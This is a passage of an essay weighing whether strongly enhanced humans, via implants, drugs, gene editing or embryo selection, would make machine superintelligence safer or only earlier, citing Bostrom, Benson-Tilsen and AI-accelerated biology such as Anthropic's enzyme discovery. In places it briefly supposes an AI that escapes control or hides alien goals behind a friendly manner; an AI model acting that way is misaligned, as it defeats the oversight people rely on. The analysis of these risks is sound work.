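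The operation carries risks, including bleeding and infection. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reported in January 2026 that Neuralink had seen no serious adverse events. With only 21 participants, that record is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 13 per cent. The older BrainGate trial reported in 2023 on 14 people who had lived with implants for a combined 33 years. They had six serious device-related events, but no deaths, brain infections or lasting added disability.

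That is a reasonable risk for someone who cannot speak. A healthy scientist would be risking the ability the surgery was meant to improve, and regulators would want strong evidence of a benefit before allowing it. But that evidence can only come from operating on people whose thinking is normal. Some of these people could be patients who need an implant for paralysis and agree to have extra electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

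### Drugs and stimulation without surgery

Drugs are the easiest method to test. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled studies of several drugs in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, improved scores on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved them by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. If those gains applied to an IQ test, they would equal about 3 and 2 points. The gains came mostly from attention and memory, and lasted only while the drug was active.

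Better attention may not lead to better answers. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people these same three drugs, or a placebo, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit into a knapsack, a problem that is hard to solve well. On the drugs, people spent more time and moved more items around, but made worse choices. Those who did best on the placebo tended to get worse by the most on the drugs. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to give stimulants to brilliant researchers, though one laboratory puzzle is very different from years of work on a problem.

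Stimulation through the scalp has produced some larger effects, mainly in older people. Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that weak alternating currents, applied for 20 minutes a day over four days, improved memory for word lists in people aged 65 and over for at least a month. Results in younger healthy people have been inconsistent, and a 2015 review of single sessions of direct current found no reliable effect on thinking.

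Benson-Tilsen offers a plausible reason such methods would disappoint. He suspects that magnetic stimulation mostly brings people up from a bad state, for example by loosening an inhibition. Since people already have good days, this might give them more hours at their best without raising their peak ability. The extra hours would still be valuable to a laboratory, but they would not amount to strong enhancement.

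A more ambitious idea is to find the molecules that let a child's brain learn easily, and give them to adults. A small experiment in 2013 offered a hint that this is possible. Few adults can learn to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, but healthy men did better at learning this after two weeks on valproate, an epilepsy drug. Nobody knows whether the same approach could work for reasoning, and Benson-Tilsen warns that some connections a child's brain discards may be impossible to recover.

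### Gene editing and transplants in adults

Adult gene editing would use the same data as genetic selection. Doctors would deliver editing molecules to a patient's neurons to change many of the genetic variants associated with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would count as strong enhancement, and adult gene editing would be the fastest way to achieve it if it worked.

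Gene editing could raise an adult's intelligence less than an embryo's, because many of the relevant genes act while the brain is forming, and some are no longer active in adults. The treatment would also miss many cells. Suppose a set of edits would add 50 IQ points to an embryo. If half of that effect depended on childhood development and the edits reached half of the neurons, an adult would gain about 12 points. DNA damage would also matter more than it does in laboratory stem cells, because most of an adult's neurons can't be replaced.

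The first obstacle to enhancing adults through gene editing is delivering the edits to enough brain cells. Doctors can already treat a rare childhood disease by injecting a virus that carries one working gene into a small region deep in the brain, but enhancement would need hundreds of edits in billions of cells across the whole cortex.

Benson-Tilsen imagines growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them into an adult's brain. This would increase the brain's total number of neurons by little more than 0.1 per cent, so the new cells would have to be exceptionally useful to make a difference. He suspects that long-range communication might limit thinking more than the number of neurons does, in which case extra cells would help even less.

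Surgeons have shown that transplanted neurons can survive. Two trials published in 2025 put laboratory-grown cells into 19 people with Parkinson's disease, to replace cells that the disease had destroyed. The best evidence that a transplant could improve a healthy brain comes from mice. In 2013 Han and colleagues put human glial cells, which support neurons, into newborn mice, which grew up to learn faster than normal. But the cells went in at birth and spread as the brain grew, and getting them to spread through an adult brain would be much harder.

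No trial seems to have tested whether editing or transplants raise intelligence in healthy people, so there are no measured effects to compare with the small gains from drugs.

### Why adult methods may take decades

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons in the *FAQ*, besides the long series of slow experiments described earlier, for expecting adult enhancement to take decades. One is that animal tests are little help. They can show whether an implant or injection is safe, but testing a monkey's intelligence wouldn't show whether the same treatment would make a person better at mathematics.

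An adult who received a million new connections might also need years to develop ways of thinking that used them, as a child does. A researcher who tested the patient after six months might therefore abandon a method that would have worked. Waiting longer would avoid that mistake but lengthen each experiment further.

The adult brain is also harder to change safely. During childhood, development corrects for many small disturbances, so a brain with a genetic change usually still works. In adults, that process has largely finished, and many brain connections have become fixed. The skull, the blood-brain barrier, and the immune system all keep treatments out.

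He estimates that each tenfold increase in electrodes might take several years of research. Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million requires three such increases, which would take nine years at three years each, close to the optimistic row of the table. If researchers then needed five rounds of experiments at 18 months each to learn how to use the device, the first strong enhancement would come around 2043. The chance of this happening before AGI would be about 19 per cent if the chance of no AGI halves every seven years, and about 70 per cent on the expert panel's forecast. Both figures assume that the method works at all, which is much less certain than the schedule.

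His argument is weakest on money. He calls adult methods fairly niche, with no large group of customers, whereas many parents want healthier children. That may be true of transplants and gene editing, but investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into brain implants, and several of the companies say openly that they eventually want healthy customers. Spending on medical implants will fund better electrodes, safer surgery and longer-lasting materials whether or not anyone is trying to raise intelligence. It won't fund the experiments that enhancement needs most, because a device that restores speech doesn't have to be shown to improve its user's thinking.

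## If enhanced people came first: safer machines or only earlier ones

If strongly enhanced people arrived before machine superintelligence, they would probably speed up both alignment research and capability research, which makes AI systems more able. Machines would be safer if alignment research sped up sufficiently more than capability research. Otherwise, the machines would mostly just arrive earlier. Bostrom tentatively expects alignment research to speed up more. Benson-Tilsen agrees, though he has also listed many reasons why it might not.

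### Choosing which technology comes first

In the second-to-last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relies on a principle he calls differential technological development: people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Bostrom is willing to suppose that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, as long as research continues. How much harm each one does could still depend on when it is developed, by whom and in what circumstances. Scientists often object that holding back a technology is futile because somebody else will develop it. Bostrom points out that the same reasoning would make extra government funding pointless, yet scientists hardly ever raise it when they are offered the money.

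For safety, he would rather have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. A well-made superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. People who built superintelligence first would therefore face one danger instead of two, which might justify that order even if superintelligence were the more dangerous technology.

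Enhanced people, unlike nanotechnology, might make superintelligence safer. But Bostrom includes tools for biomedical enhancement among the technologies that could be dangerous in human hands, which might seem a reason to put enhancement after superintelligence too. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's arguments, shows the same principle supporting both sides, because enhancement is a possible path to superintelligence and also a way to prepare for it.

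### Risks that build up and risks that people take once

Bostrom separates two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from the world being in a certain condition, and the total risk grows the longer that condition lasts. For example, the longer countries keep nuclear weapons without a reliable way to prevent war, the more likely a nuclear war becomes. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, because running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. The arrival of superintelligence might also be a step risk, in which case preparation would matter much more than speed.

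Suppose, for illustration, that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting ten years would then add about 1 percentage point of risk. If the extra preparation reduced the risk from superintelligence from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, the total risk would fall from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. But if the other dangers carried a 1 per cent risk each year, waiting would raise the total to about 23 per cent.

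Bostrom thinks the current state risk is low. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations, so something may usually destroy civilisations before they spread. Runaway AI is probably not the cause, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible as its makers. Other dangers may therefore be worse than they look. Readers replied that an AI could destroy its makers and never spread. The argument is also very indirect, since life may be rare.

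Faster progress can reduce state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology. That would favour enhancement, but the argument doesn't settle the effect on step risks, where a faster arrival may leave people less prepared.

These comparisons give future generations as much weight as people alive today. Delay is worse for people alive today, because about 60 million of them die each year and a superintelligence might have saved some. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a later analysis in which Bostrom takes their point of view. Old and sick people have more reason to accept the risks of AI, because they have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a safer version. Delaying AI for twenty years while enhanced children grew up would therefore be in the interests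 of people alive now only if it reduced the risk a great deal.

### Why Bostrom favours enhancement

Enhancement would probably bring superintelligence sooner, so Bostrom asks whether smarter people with less time would prepare better than unenhanced people with more time. He thinks this depends on what they have to prepare for.

He imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation. To prepare for it, countries would have to learn to live in peace, which might take generations of experience however clever their citizens were. Enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner. Alignment requires foresight and theory instead, because nobody can practise on a superintelligence that has already escaped control. The outcome therefore depends on how much alignment research people have finished when superintelligence arrives, and how capable they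 are of using it and filling the gaps.

If enhancement sped up all research equally, superintelligence would arrive sooner, but people would have done no more alignment research by then. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect them to have done more. Greater intelligence would help alignment research more than capability research, because capability researchers can make up for a lack of brilliance with time and experiments, while alignment researchers have less opportunity to learn by trial and error. Smarter people are also more likely to realise that alignment matters and to give it priority.

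His first reason is weaker than it was in 2014. Alignment researchers now run many experiments on working AI systems, so they depend less on pure theory than he expected. But experiments on weaker systems may not show how a superintelligence would behave, and researchers would still need theory to judge whether they do.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence takes 100 units of capability research and making it safe takes 150 units of alignment research. Researchers do 10 units of each a year. Capability research finishes after 10 years and alignment research after 15, so the superintelligence arrives when alignment research is only two-thirds complete.

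| Effect of enhancement | Capability finished | Alignment finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 15 years |
| Both twice as fast | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Capability 1.3 times as fast, alignment twice as fast | 7.7 years | 7.5 years |
| Capability twice as fast, alignment 1.3 times as fast | 5 years | 11.5 years |
| Capability 1.3 times and alignment twice as fast, but only from year 5 | 8.8 years | 10 years |

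Doubling both speeds halves the gap in years but leaves the same 50 units of alignment research unfinished when the machine arrives. For alignment to finish first, its speedup factor has to be more than 1.5 times that of capability. In the third row the ratio is 1.54, and alignment research finishes about ten weeks before the machine arrives.

The last row shows how much timing matters. After five ordinary years, capability has 50 units left and alignment has 100, so alignment needs to speed up by twice as much as capability. With the speeds in the third row, alignment would finish second if the enhanced researchers started more than about eight and a half months late. This counts against genetic enhancement, whose first researchers are at least twenty years away. If capability research halted for the first five years while alignment work continued, both would have 100 units left, and alignment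 would need to speed up only slightly more than capability.

Many forecasters think AGI is close, so enhanced researchers will probably come first only if something delays AI. If governments delay it, the law might keep enhanced people out of capability research while they work on alignment. If AI stalls because researchers lack an important idea, enhanced people might supply it. The two kinds of delay could therefore have opposite effects on safety, even if the same people arrived in the same year.

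### Reasons to expect safer machines

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment can be solved, but only by people who can reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly thought they were close to making gold. To show that people can do better, they cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from relatively little evidence, decades before satellite clocks would have made its effects obvious. If alignment needs this kind of insight, a few exceptional people might achieve more than thousands of good ones.

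In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes generally need more ideas than bad ones. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future.) Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it's easier to build an AI that does great damage than one that reliably helps people. Capability researchers can learn from repeated failures, while alignment researchers may get only one attempt at a superintelligence. Extra brainpower should therefore help alignment research more than capability research.

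This reasoning is strongest if the first serious failure kills everyone. If weaker AI systems fail in ways people survive, alignment researchers can learn from mistakes too, and they need less of the rare ability that enhancement would supply.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect enhanced people to keep human motives. Somewhat smarter people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI might have alien goals even if it sounded friendly. This gives enhanced people an advantage over AI in alignment research. But human motives do not guarantee safety. They include greed and rivalry, and the people now competing to build superintelligence have them too.

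Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter AI developers would be more afraid of what they were building. He compares them to someone who knows that a needle has just been in a patient with HIV. The virus is invisible, but anyone who understands infection would pull their arm away. He accepts that clever people can fool themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger feels more concrete. If many people plainly more capable than today's developers said AGI must not be built, developers could no longer dismiss their critics as not understanding the technology.

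He also suspects that some clever children turn to AI after growing up lonely or bullied, because they can work on it without much help or permission. He says this might describe 4 per cent or 40 per cent of them. Children with many equally clever friends might prefer to work with other people. He calls this speculative.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a more general argument for enhancement in *The Reversal Test*. They ask people who think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would have good ones. Most would say no, so they must think that the present level is about the best one. That would be quite a coincidence, because intelligence could take many different values. If these people can't explain the coincidence, they may be biased towards the way things are.

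There is good evidence that people have this bias. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose between combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with a reliable supply chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers in the study had. Most customers with that service also preferred to keep it.

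Some people might oppose any change in intelligence, up or down, because change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for this objection. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and nobody can remove it. Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that makes up for the loss, and almost everyone would accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, so people become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would poison the water to prevent that. But the outcome is the same as if people had used the gene therapy without ever being poisoned, so it's hard to see why enhancement would have been bad.

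Benson-Tilsen applies the first test to AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He says this is not a proof.

The first line is less obvious for AI risk than for human welfare in general. If people were slightly less intelligent, they might take decades longer to build a superintelligence. Someone who thinks humanity mainly needs time could accept that lower intelligence would reduce the danger from AI and still oppose it because it would harm medicine and everything else. That person passes the test without claiming that the present level of intelligence is best.

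Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test gives a less definite answer for large changes, and strong enhancement would be a large change. A small increase in intelligence might improve things while a large one overshoots the best level.

Bostrom and Ord also argue that the costs of adjusting to enhancement would be temporary and the benefits permanent. This is reasonable for two of their examples, school curricula and tax codes. But if the disruption weakened control of AI at the critical moment, a temporary cost could do permanent harm. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argues more generally that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The test is a good reply to people who simply dislike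 change, but it is only weak evidence about which kind of research would gain more.

### Reasons to expect only earlier machines

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen looks for reasons to think his own project would do harm. He doesn't believe many of them, but some give him "real pause". He assumes that anyone could use the enhancement, because limiting it to trustworthy people would be unfair and probably impossible.

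His first worry is exploratory AI research, in which people look for new ideas instead of running proven ones on more computers. This work depends heavily on difficult ideas, so enhancement might speed it up more than most other research. It is also the hardest kind to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use but can't easily find a mathematician with a laptop. A halt that worked against today's companies might therefore fail against a generation of enhanced researchers.

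Large AI companies would also gain in hiring, because they could offer enhanced people more money than alignment groups could. Young researchers already join these companies despite years of public warnings. A company or government that expected enhanced rivals to overtake it might also hurry to finish its own AI first.

Regulation would probably speed up less, because it depends on explaining the danger to politicians, negotiating treaties and giving people time to change their minds. Most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults. Benson-Tilsen compares the situation to tax evasion, where inspectors can cope until evaders get far enough ahead, and then control may break down suddenly.

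Extra researchers might also help alignment less than they help capability research. In capability research, a hundred people can try a hundred ideas, quickly see which ones work and combine the best. A newcomer to alignment first has to understand why many earlier ideas failed, and a new discovery often just rules out another approach. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment therefore benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while capability research also benefits from people who are only fairly intelligent.

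A small rise in average intelligence has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. On a bell curve, adding 5 IQ points to everyone would roughly double the number of people above 130 and almost quadruple the number above 160. This weakens the worry that weak enhancement is dangerous because it produces far more fairly intelligent people than geniuses. The worry is more serious if only some people use the technology, or if the IQ scale means little at such high levels.

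Even equal gains might not be enough, because the builders of a safe superintelligence need nearly all the same capability research as a competitor who ignores alignment. If enhancement speeds up both projects equally, the competitor still finishes first, as in the second row of the worked example.

A powerful enhancement method would probably also spread and speed up economic growth worldwide. If solving alignment mainly requires a few people to think for a long time, a slower-growing world may have a better chance of solving it, because less money would be available for computer chips in the meantime. But a richer society could afford more safety research and might feel less need to gamble on AI. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

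Benson-Tilsen usually replies that solving these problems takes brainpower too. If society steers clever people into dangerous work, for example, somebody has to work out how to change that, and smarter people would be better at it. This is true, but it doesn't address the worry that the smarter people would do the dangerous work instead.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen also worries that a higher IQ might make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The child might do little damage if it also had an adult's self-control, but without that self-control the result would be a disaster.

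The computer engineer Wei Dai supported this worry in a comment on the essay. He estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, a figure he later reduced to six or seven million, and observed that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years earlier, he said, they might never have thought about it, but that was no longer a good excuse. Dai concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to what he calls strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. If so, enhanced people might create new dangers faster than anyone deals with them.

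Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking about this question. He guessed that strategic competence requires high intelligence and other rare traits that nobody has identified. He thought a higher IQ would still help people who already have those traits a lot. People without them could compensate with intelligence, but they would need a lot more of it and would also have to learn good ideas from the people around them. He concluded that enhancement would still be very valuable, but that researchers should also look for ways to encourage the other traits, including through better parenting.

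Dai's observation is weaker than it appears, because almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on AI risk. Suppose that 3,000 people do, and that half of them have IQs above 145. That would be about one in 4,300 people at that level, compared with one in several million of everyone else. High intelligence could therefore make people over a thousand times more likely to work on the problem, and nearly all brilliant people would still be doing something else. But high intelligence probably also makes people much more likely to work on AI capabilities, where there are more jobs and money. Dai's conclusion would hold if it raised both likelihoods by the same factor.

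A related reason to doubt that intelligence is what alignment lacks is that the work also needs patience, humility about one's own ideas and the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail, none of which IQ tests measure directly. If today's best researchers could solve alignment in a century of unhurried work, time and judgment would be scarcer than intelligence, and an enhancement that took decades of their time would not be worth it. If they could never solve it, losing those decades would hardly matter.

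### Whether moral enhancement should come first

Some philosophers think moral enhancement should come before cognitive enhancement. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) starts from the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups cause ever greater harm, for example with biological weapons, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. In a population of billions, a few people will always want to use such weapons. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education can deal with this danger, so they recommend looking for genetic or other biological ways to make people more moral.

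Another philosopher, John Harris, had already criticised their earlier work. He wrote in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that they seemed to want cognitive enhancement to wait until moral enhancement was infallible, available to everyone and compulsory. He thinks moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking, so delaying cognitive enhancement would delay moral improvement too. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, he also regards cognitive enhancement as humanity's best defence against disaster. Persson and Savulescu deny that cognitive enhancement is enough by itself.

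Fenton made a more practical objection in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Nobody yet knows how to enhance people's morals substantially, and faster scientific progress may be the only way to find out. One possible compromise would be to let researchers working on moral enhancement improve their own minds first, and to require everyone else who wants cognitive enhancement to accept moral enhancement too. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an improvement. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* notes that critics have attacked moral enhancement heavily because people disagree about right and wrong.

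Benson-Tilsen starts from the same claim as Persson and Savulescu, that harm is easier than help, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He reasons that people are already clever enough to do terrible harm, so extra intelligence mostly helps with the harder task of doing good. Persson and Savulescu reason that extra intelligence would enable more people to do terrible harm. Benson-Tilsen's argument fits AI better if today's developers will soon build a superintelligence anyway. Persson and Savulescu's fits better if those developers need an idea that only enhanced people could find, because enhancement would then create a danger that didn't exist before.

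Their argument also concerns people who want to do harm. Most AI developers don't, and the danger from AI comes more from haste, competition and mistakes. Moral enhancement could still help if it made developers less willing to risk strangers' lives for money or fame. But waiting for it would delay cognitive enhancement by an unknown number of years, and AI development would continue in the meantime unless governments stopped it.

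### How to find the real ratio

The speeds in the worked example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Researchers could begin by testing how much difference ability makes to alignment work and to capability work. They could hide flaws in AI systems and see who finds them, then ask the same people to make a system learn faster. If people with IQs around 145 found three times as many flaws as people with IQs around 130, but improved learning speed only 1.5 times as much, alignment would gain twice as much as capability. That is more than the worked example requires at the start. The result might not hold for people with IQs of 180, and too few of them exist to test it.

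A second experiment could test whether more intelligent researchers are better at judging when they are right. Researchers of varying ability would predict which safety methods will survive attacks by a rival team, and the organisers would compare the predictions with the results. If the most able researchers were just as overconfident as the others, that would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that somewhat smarter people would recognise a real solution.

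Psychologists have followed mathematically gifted children for decades, and could use their career records to count how many now work on AI capabilities, alignment or regulation. The trend among the youngest would be the most useful, since they chose their careers after warnings about AI had become common. If ten joined capability research for every one who joined alignment, each alignment researcher would need to have a much larger effect than each capability researcher to make up for the difference.

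AI assistance offers another comparison, because AI systems now do a good deal of both capabilities and alignment research. METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving as a result, and a similar estimate for alignment would show how much that field gains from extra intellectual labour. The alignment estimate might understate what enhanced people could do, because AI is best at work with easily checked answers, and much alignment work has answers that are hard to check.

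The amount of work left is harder to estimate. The required advantage of 1.5 times comes entirely from assuming that alignment needs 150 units of work and capability needs 100. If alignment needed 300 units, its speedup would have to be more than three times that of capability. Only progress on alignment itself, not tests of the researchers, could show how much work remains.

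## If machines come first: what becomes of human enhancement

Human-level AI could do much of the research that strong enhancement still needs, so enhancement might arrive sooner. But AI can't shorten the time enhanced children take to grow up. Superintelligence might also leave people with little need for enhancement, or no chance to use it.

### A century of science in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It counts a system as AGI if the system outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

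Their argument starts from the amount of research labour, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year for humans. They estimate that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by about 25 a year. That makes little difference while AI does a small share of the work. But once AI matched the effort of all human researchers, the combined total would grow about 13-fold in the next year, from two units (one human and one AI) to 26.

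Progress would not speed up by the same factor, because researchers also need equipment and experimental results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields like mathematics, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Much of the research on enhancement also depends on such experiments.

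Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more hopeful about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool. A larger number of brilliant researchers might have shortened that wait, and Amodei thinks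 AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei has a financial interest in this prediction, since his company sells AI to scientists. But he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He thinks various mental abilities can probably be improved "across the board", but doesn't say by how much. He expects copying a human brain into software to take longer than ten years, even with powerful AI.

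### Which stages AI can shorten

Developing an enhancement starts with finding a target, such as a set of genetic variants or a circuit in the brain. AI can already help analyse the data. Anthropic describes a laboratory that uses Claude to interpret large experiments in which scientists disable genes to see what goes wrong. Such help still needs checking. Anthropic also reports a test in which even the strongest models could not reliably retrieve virus sequences from a public database until researchers gave them a dedicated retrieval program, which raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

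Missing data is a harder problem. The best polygenic score for intelligence is based on a very short test, and analysis can't recover what that test didn't measure. Somebody would have to give many people a better test.

The second stage, design, is speeding up most clearly. Protein engineers have typically taken months to design a binder, a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic says it gave its models 48 hours to design binders for several targets. On one target, 40 per cent of Claude's designs worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of earlier entries in a human competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Testing the designs in the laboratory still took weeks. AI companies also restrict this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*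 reports that Anthropic blocks protein design on its public model Claude Fable 5 because people could misuse it.

AI can design whole genomes too, if they are small. Patrick Collison reports in *Arc Discoveries* that scientists at the Arc Institute built viruses from AI-generated genomes, and that these viruses killed bacteria effectively. Their genomes are about 5,400 letters long, whereas a human genome has about three billion. Scientists can also see within hours whether a virus kills bacteria, but they would have to wait years to learn whether a redesigned genome had made a child more intelligent.

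Living cells limit the speed of laboratory work. Human stem cells divide about once a day at best, so growing one edited cell into a million takes at least 20 days. A laboratory that made its edits in ten batches and regrew the cells after each would need about 200 days, no matter how intelligent its designers were. The later stages would take much longer.

Animal tests take longer. A macaque takes about four years to go from conception to maturity, so a regulator that wanted two healthy generations of monkeys from laboratory-made eggs would have to wait about eight years. AI might shorten this wait by finding cell tests that predict the same problems, but someone would first have to show that they were reliable.

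Amodei thinks trials in people are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Large effects are much easier to detect. Researchers would need roughly 390 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point gain in IQ, which is about what the best stimulant drug achieves. For a 30-point gain, they would need fewer than ten people in each group.

Safety tests don't get smaller in the same way. To be fairly sure that a treatment seriously harms fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. Some harms also take years to appear. Regulators might accept that uncertainty for dying patients, but they would probably be stricter about healthy volunteers.

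Official approval can be quick when governments want it to be. American regulators approved COVID vaccines in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting about one vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. Enhancement faces larger obstacles than notice periods. In an afternoon, an AI could draft an application to implant an edited embryo, but Congress would still have to drop the budget clause that bars the regulator from considering it.

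The table gives invented durations, in years, for a method that works. For a genetic method, the first children would be born during the trials, so the table counts the years they take to grow up instead of years of trials in adults.

| Stage | Without AI | With strong AI | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 5 | 0.5 | Missing data |
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | Laboratory checks |
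| Animal tests | 4 | 2 | How fast animals develop |
| Approval | 1 | 0.5 | Laws and official schedules |
| Trials in adults | 8 | 4 | Harms that appear late |
| **Total for an adult treatment** | **21** | **7.3** | |
| Growing up | 20 | 20 | Human development |
| **Total for a genetic method** | **33** | **23.3** | |

On these figures, strong AI would bring the adult treatment almost three times as fast, but the genetic method only 1.4 times as fast. If the AI arrived in 2033, the first treated adults would be ready in about 2040 and the first genetically enhanced 20-year-olds in about 2056. Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to be slower than genetic ones, but that might change if machines came first, because AI could speed up nearly everything an adult treatment needs. The AI would still have to find a treatment that works, and Amodei is very uncertain whether anyone can return an adult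 brain to a more adaptable state.

### The enzyme system that Claude's agents found

A 2026 discovery shows how far AI has got with the earliest stage. Anthropic set up a biology laboratory that spring, and in September it announced the discovery in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Together they ran for about 20,000 hours, which is about ten years of full-time work for one person.

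The agents were looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Some gene editors use them to write new sequences, so a better one might help with the hundreds of edits that strong enhancement would need. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

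Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why ordinary software might have missed the result. Such software sorts sequences by features people choose in advance, so it overlooks oddities nobody thought to list. Experts can spot these oddities but can't read billions of sequences. Claude read the DNA directly and noticed an unusual row of repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside one of the enzymes. The enzyme and repeats come from very large viruses that infect bacteria. During infection, the viruses make many RNA copies of the repeats as separate pieces, which suggests that these RNAs may guide the enzyme.

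Nobody knows what the system does, so it may have no practical use (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). The biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Biologists first noticed its repeats in the 1980s, and the agents' result is at about that stage. To speed up gene editing substantially, AI would also have to shorten the work that comes next, which took 25 years for CRISPR.

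Credit for the finding is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked at the University of Copenhagen, said it matched unpublished work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

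If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is weaker evidence that AI can choose promising research by itself, though Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Whoever is right, the dispute could also slow later research, because Mestre has stopped using Claude. If other scientists fear losing credit and keep their results away from AI systems, those systems will have even less biological data, which is already scarce.

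Neuroscience offers a less contentious example. In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute, which helped map the cubic millimetre of mouse brain described earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that AI agents are meant to take over slow analysis and coordination to give people more time for discoveries. AI also helps decode the signals from brain implants, but none of this work has yet raised a healthy person's intelligence.

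### Safe, unsafe or delayed superintelligence

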